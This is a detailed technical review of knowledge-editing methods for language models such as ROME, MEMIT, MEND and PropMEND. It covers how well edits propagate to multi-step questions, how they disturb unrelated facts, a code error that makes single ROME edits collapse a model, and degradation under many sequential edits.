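The first four tests measure propagation and the last two measure locality. Cohen and colleagues scored a method only on successful edits, and only on questions whose underlying facts the model could output correctly before the edit. An answer counted as right if the correct name appeared within 20 tokens.

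Every method reached at least 86.8% accuracy on the alias test with every model. The other three propagation tests were much harder. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of edits.

| Method | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% |

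ROME did better on larger models, and far better on obscure subjects than on popular ones. On GPT-J, it passed 53.8% of the logical tests for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects are harder because more facts depend on each edit.

Cohen and colleagues read 200 wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model edited with ROME. The model gave the original answer in only 20.5% of them, wrote something like "unknown" in 45%, and produced a new error or unrelated text in 34.5%.

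### Questions with several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested longer chains of facts. One question asks for the city where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters. Before editing, the chain runs from WALL-E to Andrew Stanton, to Pixar, to Emeryville. Two edits then make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow to Beijing. Watt worked for that university, so the correct answer becomes Beijing.

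The main set has 9,218 cases, each with two to four steps and one to four edits. Zhong and colleagues used a subset of 3,000, and included only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall. The table shows GPT-J's results when they edited the facts for one case at a time. The unedited model's scores are for the old answers.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Every fact in the chain recalled | Question answered directly | Question answered with written reasoning |
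|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could state every necessary fact in 91.3% of cases but combined the facts correctly in only 7.0%, so failed edits can't explain the low score. Even 7.0% is a lenient score, because each question came in three wordings and one right answer was enough. Some of the weakness existed before the edits, when GPT-J knew all the facts but answered only 40.5% of the questions.

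A second set, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases based on real changes, such as a new head of government. The unedited GPT-J answered 34.3% of the questions correctly when it answered directly. After editing, the score was 16.0% with MEND and 0.3% with either ROME or MEMIT. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, these scores rose to 38.2% with MEND, 11.3% with ROME and 4.8% with MEMIT.

In September 2024, Zhong and colleagues corrected the 3,000-case subset because some of its cases conflicted. Cases can conflict when an edit for one question changes a fact that another question depends on. This matters mainly when a test applies the edits for many cases to the same model, so scores for large batches are hard to compare between the original and corrected versions. The results above should be less affected.

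### Why a fact fails as the second step

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answers "Hartford" when asked for the capital of Spain, but still answers "Madrid" when asked for the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship.

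ROME and MEMIT attach the new value to a key that arises in early or middle layers at the subject's last token. The second question never mentions Spain, so it has no such token. Zhang and colleagues propose that the model first derives "Spain" at the last token of the prompt, and that deeper feed-forward layers then retrieve the capital. Those layers still contain the old association.

They looked for this process in the unedited GPT-J by converting the hidden state at the last token into token probabilities. On two-step questions, the probability of the unnamed intermediate subject (such as "Spain") peaked in layers 15 to 17, and that of the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When the question named the subject, there was no such peak before the answer's.

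To test whether the model was using this information, they altered the hidden state to make the intermediate subject improbable while changing the scores of other words as little as possible. Making this change in layers 17 to 19 lowered the probability of the final answer. Making an unrelated word improbable in the same way had no noticeable effect.

A similar experiment on feed-forward outputs pointed to layers 17 to 21. This evidence is weaker because Zhang and colleagues measured the effect in the altered output itself, not in the model's final answer.

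The explanation also predicts that an edited fact will work better as the first step of a question than as the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this with PMET, which changes early layers. GPT-J answered 64.29% of questions correctly when the edited fact came first, up from 50.62% before editing, and 2.93% when it came second, down from 41.72%. On MQuAKE questions where the edited fact came late in the chain, the model gave the old answer 41.85% of the time after PMET's edits, almost as often as before (44.27%).

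In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ROME at different depths of GPT-J. The last column of the table shows how often the model recalled the second-step fact when asked about it directly with different wording.

| Edited layers | Two-step questions, edited fact first | Two-step questions, edited fact second | Second-step fact asked directly |
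|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 79.7% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% | 72.1% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% | 52.6% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 28.1% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 91.6% |

Early edits worked best for the first step and late edits for the second, as the explanation predicts. But a late edit alone failed on 90% of second-step questions, partly because late edits don't generalise well even to rewordings. The average cosine similarity between a subject's keys in the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

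First-step edits can also make the model give the intermediate answer instead of the final one. If an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the world's tallest building, a model asked which country the tallest building is in may reply "Eiffel Tower" instead of "France". After edits to layer 5, the intermediate answer replaced 29.8% of the final answers that would otherwise have been right, compared with 3.2% in the unedited model.

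### Editing the deeper layers as well

Editing six layers at once raised the average accuracy on two-step questions from 16.1% to 31.6%. But the edits did too much damage to be useful. On 100 CounterFact records, the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, and the model's free text became highly repetitive.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, IFMET, edits the early layers in the usual way, then makes a second edit in deeper layers using a two-step prompt, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". The key for the second edit therefore comes from a context in which the model has to infer "Spain". After IFMET edits, the model answered 23.04% of MQuAKE questions correctly without written reasoning and 31.01% with it, compared with 11.17% and 17.04% after PMET edits.

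Both the deeper layers and the two-step prompt are necessary. The next table shows the results on a smaller set of questions when Zhang and colleagues left out one part at a time.

| Version | Multi-step questions | Edited fact recalled |
|---|---|---|
| PMET | 15.94% | 88.21% |
| IFMET | 28.38% | 99.56% |
| Two-step prompt, but no deeper layers | 15.07% | 99.56% |
| Deeper layers, but no two-step prompt | 17.69% | 100.00% |
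| No ordinary edit in early layers | 23.14% | 66.59% |

This is good evidence that second-step recall needs its own edit. IFMET's overall scores are less certain evidence of propagation, because Zhang and colleagues built the two-step prompts from MQuAKE's facts, and some of those prompts may have required the same reasoning as the test questions. The problem IFMET addresses also affects newer methods, since *CaKE* (2025) lists AlphaEdit with ROME and MEMIT among the methods that edit early layers.

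### PropMEND: training an editor on consequences

MEND's editor network learns to make an edit reach rewordings, so it has little reason to make the edit reach anything further. With PropMEND, Liu and colleagues replaced the rewordings in its training with questions about consequences. For the new fact "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK", one such question asks in what year the UK's prime minister was born. If $q_1, \dots, q_P$ are these questions and $a_1, \dots, a_P$ their answers, the edit loss becomes

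$$L_e = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \log p'(a_i \mid q_i),$$

where $p'$ again gives the edited model's probabilities. The editor learns from many facts and their consequences. When it later edits a new fact, it receives only the sentence that states the fact.

Liu and colleagues made two other changes to MEND. PropMEND computes its gradient from every token of a sentence rather than only from the answer to a question, so the new fact can be given as ordinary text. It also edits lower layers than MEND, which usually edits the last three.

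They trained the editor on 3,686 RippleEdits examples and tested it on another 500, using Llama-3.2-1B. For nearly a third of the test questions, the answer appeared in the edit itself, so a model could get them right by copying. The table separates these from the questions that required another fact. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

| Method | Propagation, answer stated in the edit | Propagation, answer not stated | Facts that should not change, answer not stated |
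|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| Fact placed in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Fine-tuning all weights on the sentence | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| MEND, standard | 64.5% | 8.2% | 23.6% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

Fine-tuning and standard MEND mostly taught the model to repeat the edited sentence. On questions that also needed another fact, both did slightly worse than leaving the model unedited. PropMEND raised accuracy on these questions from 9.2% to 22.4%, the same as putting the edited fact in the prompt.

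The editor may have produced some of this gain by making the model better at RippleEdits questions in general, rather than by propagating the edit. Accuracy also rose from 27.7% to 35.4% on facts that the edit shouldn't affect.

The scores are also low because some questions depend on facts that the model never learned. A model that never learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are can't name the prime minister's sibling, however well the edit worked. Cohen and colleagues removed such questions for each model separately, which left GPT-2 XL with only 29% of the tests on recent facts. Liu and colleagues kept them all to test every method on the same questions, which makes a score near 100% unlikely.

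### Familiar and unfamiliar facts

Liu and colleagues built Controlled RippleEdit to distinguish between a model that lacks the related facts and one that knows them but fails to connect them to an edit. The set presents each new fact in a short story about an invented person or company. In one, Adam Jacobson was born in the United States, spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China. The model might have to name the currency of the country where he was born. The real countries, people and works in the stories are well known, and the model also received extra training on 500 questions about such real-world facts.

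The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. The last three columns are for tests where the editor's training did not include the real-world entities, the relations in the questions, or both.

| Method | Familiar entities and relations | New entities | New relations | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.0% | 6.8% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Fact placed in the prompt | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
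| MEMIT | 16.0% | 16.1% | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| MEND, standard | 12.3% | 9.9% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 34.7% | 33.3% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger editor and more training examples | 98.5% | 42.2% | 42.9% | 17.8% |

PropMEND matched the prompt on familiar material but fell far behind it on everything else. A larger editor (3.4 billion parameters instead of 163 million), trained on 30,000 examples instead of 4,000, was nearly perfect on familiar material but made no difference when both entities and relations were new. This suggests that the editor mainly learns to connect new facts to the particular entities and relations in its training data, and learns little about propagating facts in general.

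The training questions mattered most. In a version of PropMEND that edits fewer layers, replacing questions about consequences with rewordings reduced accuracy on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%. Computing the gradient from the answers alone reduced it to 42.5%, and editing the topmost layers instead, to 41.2%.

Liu and colleagues tested only single edits with short answers. In preliminary trials, PropMEND tended to make longer answers worse.

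### Putting the fact in the prompt, or retrieving it

Putting the new fact in the prompt is a simple alternative to editing, and it can work better. Cohen and colleagues began each prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. Averaged over all groups of RippleEdits, this beat ROME by more than 10 percentage points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA. Its errors were also less harmful, because the model more often declined to answer. In the sample of wrong answers from LLaMA, it declined 71% of the time when the fact was in the prompt, compared with 45% after a ROME edit.

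Liu and colleagues found that an unchanged Qwen-2.5-1.5B took 61 seconds to answer 50 examples. Adding the facts to the prompts made no real difference to this time, while PropMEND added 102 seconds and MEMIT added 1,059. PropMEND also has an editor that must be trained first.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to editing, because the experimenter already knows which fact each question needs and puts only that fact in the prompt. In practice, a system with thousands of corrections has to find the relevant ones. Like SERAC, Zhong and colleagues' MeLLo stores the edits as text, but it needs no extra training and has the language model do most of the work itself:

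1. The model breaks the question into simpler ones and writes the first, such as "Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse?"
2. It gives a tentative answer from its own knowledge.
3. A search program finds the stored edit closest in meaning to the simpler question.
4. The model checks whether that edit contradicts its answer, and corrects the answer if so.
5. It moves on to the next simpler question, or gives the final answer.

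The table compares MeLLo with MEMIT and MEND as the number of cases edited together grows. All models wrote out their reasoning.

| Method | MQuAKE, 1 case | MQuAKE, 3,000 cases | MQuAKE-T, 1 case | MQuAKE-T, 1,868 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 11.8% | 5.4% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-J, MEND | 11.7% | 6.1% | 38.2% | 4.6% |
| GPT-J, MeLLo | 38.9% | 14.2% | 85.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-3.5, MeLLo | 52.1% | 30.9% | 91.1% | 85.5% |

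MeLLo did much better than weight editing, though its accuracy also fell as the store grew, since it has to find every relevant edit among more candidates. With GPT-3.5, a stronger model, the decline on real-world changes was small. MeLLo also works on models whose weights are not public, and removing a correction requires only deleting a sentence. But each question takes several calls to the model as well as searches.

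These results favour putting the facts in the prompt when whoever runs the model can control its prompts. Editing the weights makes more sense when the model will be used without a store of facts, for example because other people will download and run it.

### Models that write out their reasoning

The failures on MQuAKE come mostly from older models that had to answer immediately. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested edited chat models the way people use them. They inserted false facts from the EVOKE data set, then sent multi-step questions as ordinary chat messages without instructions on how to answer. Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rated how well each reply agreed with the new fact from 0 to 5, and Ye and colleagues converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100.

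| Model | No edit | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.4 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 5.0 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

These are average ratings, not percentages of correct answers. For ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 56.7% of replies got the full 5 points and 24.2% got none, so the model usually either used the new fact properly or did not use it at all. Human ratings agreed closely with the judge's.

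ROME dates from 2022, so the improvement over the MQuAKE results doesn't come from a better editing method. Ye and colleagues attribute it to the models' ability to combine facts, which training on reasoning and conversation has strengthened. The edited Qwen3.5-9B worked through the first step before the second in 81.3% of its correct replies, compared with 75% before editing. MEMIT also scored higher on more capable models, from about 47 on Qwen1.5-0.5B to about 61 on Qwen3.5-9B. But the test covered only four models from different families, too few to establish the cause.

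Zhang and colleagues' account suggests why writing out the steps should help. Once the model has written "Picasso was a citizen of Spain", the key from the edit can arise at the token "Spain". The model no longer has to recall the capital of a country that it has only worked out internally.

But EVOKE doesn't seem to test this case. Ye and colleagues describe questions in which the edited fact is the first step and the model already knows the second, which is the easier order. Some methods also still do poorly when the model writes out its reasoning. On Llama-3.1-8B, MEND scored only 9.6 and fine-tuning 17.8, even though both had installed the edited fact in over 99% of cases.

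### Which facts ought to change?

All these tests assume that somebody can say what follows from an edit, but often the edit doesn't settle it. For example, one RippleEdits edit gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Cohen and colleagues say that Prince's mother should stay the same, but one of their rules for generating test questions is that siblings have the same mother, which would make Carminowe's mother Prince's too. The two could also be half-brothers, in which case neither mother would need to change.

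Other edits also leave it unclear which related facts should change. If Lionel Messi joins Inter Miami, his league changes, but his country of residence only probably does. If an edit places Rome in France, Cohen and colleagues expect the language spoken there to change too, though Romans could presumably keep speaking Italian under a French government. Whether the language changes depends on how Rome came to be in France, which the edit doesn't specify.

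Liu and colleagues cite *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) as a survey of such open problems in revising a model's beliefs. Deciding which other facts should change is hardest when the edited fact is invented, as in most of CounterFact, MQuAKE and EVOKE, because there is no real situation to check. After a real change, such as Rishi Sunak becoming prime minister, an editor can look up who the prime minister's wife is. But supplying only the new prime minister's name still doesn't specify which other facts depend on it.

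Ye and colleagues also argue, in mathematical terms, that fitting an edit more closely can't determine its consequences. An edit specifies the probability of one piece of text, and infinitely many models could fit that text equally well yet give different answers to every question the edit doesn't mention. The consequences have to come from something else, such as the design of the editing method, the examples an editor network trained on, or the model's own reasoning when it answers.

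## Does one edit disturb neighbouring facts and unrelated answers?

A single edit usually leaves most unrelated answers unchanged, but the standard tests miss some of the damage. An edit can change the model's answers about other facts involving the same subject, make it assign the new object to similar subjects, or make it worse at generating text in general.

An edit often damages other facts about the same subject. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL passed only 41.1% of tests on those facts. Damage to similar subjects looks much rarer on CounterFact, where Meng and colleagues found that the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 78.1% to 75.4% after ROME edits. The drop is small partly because of how the test works.

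### Mentioning the edited fact first

CounterFact's neighbouring prompts don't mention the edited subject, so the key that ROME edits is unlikely to arise while the model answers them. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) tested prompts that do mention the subject. They used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the prompt also mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Related words such as "Vatican" also became more likely. They call this the problem of "loud facts".

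CounterFact+ tests whether an edit disturbs neighbouring facts by putting the edited fact in front of each neighbouring prompt. One prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model passes if it still gives French a higher probability than English. Each test follows a single edit.

| Model and method | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
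|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no edit | 78% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 76% | 14% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77% | 32% |
| GPT-J, no edit | 83% | 63% |
| GPT-J, constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 79% | 33% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 82% | 40% |

The unedited models also do worse on CounterFact+, perhaps because language models tend to repeat words they have just read, so the fair comparison is with the unedited model on the same prompts. On CounterFact+, GPT-J scores 30 points lower when edited with ROME than when unedited, and 23 points lower when edited with MEMIT. On CounterFact, the gaps are only 4 points and 1 point. This substantial damage matters in practice because people often mention a fact and then ask about something else, though Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues did not test whole conversations.

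This probably happens because the new value enters the hidden state at the subject's name, where attention can retrieve it for any later question. Constrained fine-tuning does the least damage on this test, but its edits also work for far fewer rewordings.

Comparing the probabilities of two objects can't detect changes to other words like "Vatican", so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also computed the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models. Putting the edited fact in the prompt raised the divergence about fivefold for ROME in GPT-J and elevenfold for MEMIT, but only 1.6-fold for constrained fine-tuning. The ratios are more informative than the values, which are around 0.00001. That is smaller than the formula should give, considering how far the same edits moved the two objects' probabilities, so the values may be averages over the vocabulary instead of sums.

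### When the reference answer was never the model's answer

Many locality tests compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from the data set. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, object that the model often didn't give the reference answer even before the edit. They asked the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions, and GPT-5 nano judged that only 33% of its replies agreed with the reference answers. On CounterFact's locality prompts, 51% agreed.

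The score can miss a changed answer when the model was already wrong, as with the vice president of Mexico. Editing can even appear to help, as it did after 2,000 zsRE edits with MEMIT. The share of tokens matching the reference answers rose from 38.6% to 43.3%, although the model's most probable first token had changed on 54% of the questions.

The scoring rules cause further errors. Requiring an exact match is too strict, because it rejects "MIT" when the reference is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Only 0.5% of the replies that GPT-5 nano accepted matched the reference exactly. Counting correct tokens under teacher forcing is too lenient, as it was for edit prompts. The unedited Llama scored 40.6% by this rule on questions it had answered correctly and 37.6% on those it had answered wrongly, so the score is a very poor measure of the model's knowledge.

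Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with the unedited one at the first token after the question. One measure is the KL divergence, which they don't claim as a new idea. The other is easier to interpret. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ most probable next tokens before the edit and $S'_k$ is the set afterwards, it is

$$\mathrm{overlap}_k = \frac{|S_k \cap S'_k|}{k}.$$

If four of the five most probable tokens are still in the top five, the overlap is 80%. With $k = 1$, the overlap only measures whether the top token stayed the same.

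Measures such as the share of unchanged top tokens vary far more with the strength of an edit's safeguards than the usual comparison of the old and new objects does. On CounterFact, Liu and colleagues varied the constant $\lambda$, with which MEMIT protects ordinary outputs, from 150 to 1.5 million. The share of unchanged top tokens ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%, while scores on the usual comparison ranged from 87.1% to 89.7%.

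They also change which methods look best. The table shows results for seven of the ten methods tested, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 2,000 zsRE edits in a single batch. AdaEdit and RECT are direct-editing methods, and RLEdit is an editor network.

| Method | Edit success | Locality: tokens matching the reference | Locality: top token unchanged | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 38.1% | 38.6% | 100% | 0 |
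| AdaEdit | 92.7% | 48.0% | 13.8% | 2.19 |
| PMET | 93.2% | 47.8% | 13.1% | 2.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8% | 45.3% | 32.6% | 0.92 |
| MEMIT | 92.3% | 43.3% | 46.0% | 0.59 |
| RECT | 91.8% | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.58 |
| WISE | 40.6% | 39.3% | 53.1% | 1.75 |
| RLEdit | 71.0% | 36.7% | 1.7% | 3.51 |

Apart from RLEdit, the methods rank in nearly opposite orders on the two locality columns. AdaEdit and PMET lead on reference answers but change the model's behaviour far more than MEMIT does. WISE keeps the most top tokens, but it installs almost none of the edits. Its KL divergence is also higher than MEMIT's, so the new measures don't always rank methods the same way.

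The new rankings are also more stable across datasets. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.82 between CounterFact and zsRE for the new scores and 0.10 for the reference-based scores.

The new measures probably overstate how many facts changed, because the model's top token can change while its answer stays the same. For example, a reply that used to begin with "The" might now begin with "Hugo", the first word of the same answer. This may have happened often on zsRE, since exact matches with the reference rose from 0.2% to 5.1% after MEMIT's edits, as they would if the model had learned to reply with a bare name. The edits were also made in a batch of 2,000, so these figures don't measure how much a single edit disturbs.

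### Single edits that make a model collapse

In rare cases, one edit ruins the whole model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, applied each CounterFact edit separately to the original model and measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences, counting anything above 1,000 as a collapse. Out of 21,919 records, ROME caused 77 collapses in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b, fewer than four per thousand edits in every model.

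The worst edit to GPT-J raised its perplexity from 50 to 184,391. The model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 61% to zero. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two choices per question, it fell from 75% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Locality scores can miss such a collapse. When Yang and colleagues used ROME to change the maker of Apple's product Motion to Microsoft, GPT-2 XL received a perfect locality score, but its perplexity was 6,275. Another edit, which moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University to Toronto, scored zero for locality but left perplexity at its normal level of 68. Averaging also hides collapses, because a few ruined models hardly affect the mean over thousands of edits.

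In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that caused collapse had a subject that was a single common word at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft" or "Canada". In Llama2-7b, the subjects of such edits ended with a full stop, as in "Clint Murchison, Jr."

### Two different keys in one formula

These collapses come from an error in ROME's code, as Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, found independently. ROME's published formula uses one key throughout, the average $k_*$ over random passages placed before the subject. In some places, the code instead uses the key $k_s$ from the prompt without any passage in front. As Gupta and colleagues write it, the code computes

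$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_s)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_s}.$$

With $k_*$ in both places, the denominator is always positive. With two different keys, it can come close to zero, which makes the weight change very large. In the earlier two-entry ROME example, $C^{-1}k_*$ was $(0.25, 1)$ and the denominator was 1.25. If $k_s$ were $(0.04, 0)$, the denominator would be 0.01, and the division alone would make the change 125 times as large. The gap was similar in GPT-J, where the denominator averaged 0.04 for edits that caused collapse and 12.78 for other edits, while the numerators differed by less than a factor of two.

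The two keys are usually similar, so most edits are unaffected. They differ when the subject is the first token, because GPT-2 XL and GPT-J represent the first token of any prompt very differently from later ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the first token can attend only to itself. Supporting this, they found no such difference in the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to all the others. Position embeddings, which encode a token's place in the prompt, explain only part of the difference.

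Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral normally avoid the problem because a special marker comes before every prompt, so the subject is never first. Without the marker, they collapse too. The 21 collapses in Llama2-7b on subjects that end in a full stop remain unexplained.

Gupta and colleagues corrected the code so that it uses $k_*$ everywhere, and called the result R-ROME. They also tried p-ROME, which uses the key without a passage everywhere. The table shows their results for 5,000 separate CounterFact edits.

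| Model and method | Edit prompt | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, original ROME | 99.9% | 96.3% | 75.8% |
| GPT-J, R-ROME | 99.7% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| GPT-J, p-ROME | 99.9% | 97.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, original ROME | 99.9% | 96.4% | 75.8% |
| GPT-2 XL, R-ROME | 99.0% | 95.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, p-ROME | 99.7% | 88.7% | 76.3% |

The correction makes little difference to the average edit, especially in GPT-2 XL. Even the gain on neighbouring subjects in GPT-J is uncertain, because Meng and colleagues had measured 78.9% for the original method. The correction is valuable because it prevents collapse. On edits that had made GPT-2 XL collapse, Yang and colleagues found that it reduced the highest perplexity from 26,085 to 71, close to the unedited model's 69.

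R-ROME makes these edits safe, but most of them then fail. Only 5.2% succeeded in GPT-2 XL, 30.6% in GPT-J and 18.7% in Llama2-7b. They fail because the edit now responds to $k_*$, while the test prompt still produces $k_s$. Yang and colleagues raised success to between 91% and 100% by placing a random passage before the prompt at test time, but success on rewordings stayed between 17% and 33%. A user would also have to know which questions need the extra text.

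### Predicting which facts an edit will disturb

If edits disturb other facts in a predictable pattern, someone editing a model could check the vulnerable facts first. ROME's formula suggests one such pattern, because an edit shifts the output for another key according to how much the two keys overlap. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) test a similar idea with a measure called CLaRE in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*. For each of two facts, they run the unedited model and record the hidden state at the subject's last token, after the deepest layer that causal tracing marks as important. This is layer 9 in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and layer 18 in GPT-2 XL. The CLaRE score is the cosine similarity of the two hidden states.

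The CLaRE score was tested by editing one fact in each of 1,000 sampled pairs per model and measuring how much the model's output for the other fact changed. The test was repeated with ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, RECT and another direct-editing method, PRUNE. The score's Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings, was 0.80 to 0.92 with the change in the model's raw output scores and 0.70 to 0.85 with the change in the log-probability of the original answer. GradSim, an earlier measure that compares the gradients of two facts, reached 0.31 to 0.69 across both tests. CLaRE was also about 2.7 times faster than GradSim because it needs no gradients.

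These correlations are strong, but they probably overstate how well CLaRE would do on facts picked at random. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of output changes after an AlphaEdit edit, which makes a correlation easier to find. Their results for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. A separate layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs gives correlations of 0.62 to 0.71 at layer 9, where the main results give 0.80 to 0.88. Also, a large change in output doesn't always mean a wrong answer.

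CLaRE, applied to 11,427 facts, suggests that the facts vulnerable to an edit are often about other subjects. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined different subjects. A test limited to facts about the edited subject would miss vulnerable facts about other subjects. Baser and colleagues propose protecting such clusters during an edit but have not built this into an editing method.

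### Distance from the target

*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) measures damage by similarity of meaning instead of similarity of hidden states. It studies unlearning, which aims to remove a whole area of knowledge, rather than the editing of single facts. The researchers tested eight unlearning methods meant to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons from Llama3-8B-Instruct. They generated 352,961 multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia articles at increasing distances in meaning from the removed topics. For a question about the 2001 anthrax attacks, for instance, the article on *Bacillus anthracis* is close.

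Accuracy fell most near the target, and for nearly all methods it recovered with distance, though at different rates. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly, while TAR and GradDiff caused large losses at every distance. ELM produced nearly the same curve in Llama 3, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi models, so the pattern seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

Scores fell much more on the questions used to define the target than on questions about closely related topics. Rinberg and colleagues infer that unlearning mostly suppresses particular wordings, and that a low score on the original questions can overstate how much knowledge was removed. They also designed their tool for edits, but the size and reach of the losses they measured from unlearning can't be assumed to apply to a change in one fact.

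## Why do models degrade as edits follow one another, and what slows it?

Every edit slightly changes some outputs it should leave alone, and these changes add up. A later edit can overwrite an earlier one, and after enough edits the model also gets worse at tasks unrelated to the edited facts. Editor networks trained on long sequences of edits slow this decline considerably. On the usual tests, they preserve most of their edits after making 8,000 or more, but they still badly damage facts about similar subjects.

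### Gradual forgetting, then collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, tracked the decline edit by edit. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits in sequence to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using four random sets of facts. No subject appeared twice in a set, so no edit contradicted an earlier one.

With ROME, nearly every new edit to GPT-J worked at first, but the score on neighbouring subjects fell steadily and the model slowly lost earlier edits. After about 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the set, it abruptly lost most of its earlier edits and new ones began to fail. MEND failed almost at once. Constrained fine-tuning reliably added new facts, but the model retained only a handful at any time.

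Gupta and colleagues also tested the edited GPT-J's general abilities on four short classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive or whether a sentence is grammatical. With ROME, performance on these tasks declined in the same way as the model's memory of earlier edits, falling slowly and then collapsing at the same point.

A single edit caused each collapse. Gupta and colleagues call this a "disabling edit" and found that such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The error in ROME's code that lets a single edit ruin a model probably explains many of these cases, since about four in 1,000 random edits to GPT-J should trigger it. But correcting the code isn't enough. In Yang and colleagues' question-answering test, newer models gave almost no right answers after 1,000 edits with the corrected ROME.

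Newer models also lose general abilities when edited. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), which introduced the method RECT, found losses in reasoning, inference and question answering. The 2026 paper also tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning. The model's average accuracy on mathematics fell by 2.74 points after 10 ROME edits and by 8.37 points after 10 RECT edits, and was close to zero after 100 edits with either method. MEND reduced it to zero after only 10 edits, while AlphaEdit kept it near the original level even after 100.

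### Why later edits undo earlier ones

Edits interfere because their keys overlap. In the earlier example of cancellation in a batch, the first edit should raise one entry of a layer's output by 1 for the key $(1, 0)$, and the second should lower the same entry by 1 for the key $(1, 1)$. This time the editor makes them one after the other.

1. The first edit adds $(1, 0)$ to the weights. The output for $(1, 0)$ rises by 1, as required, but so does the output for $(1, 1)$.
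2. The second edit therefore has to lower the output for $(1, 1)$ by 2. The smallest change that does this is $(-1, -1)$.
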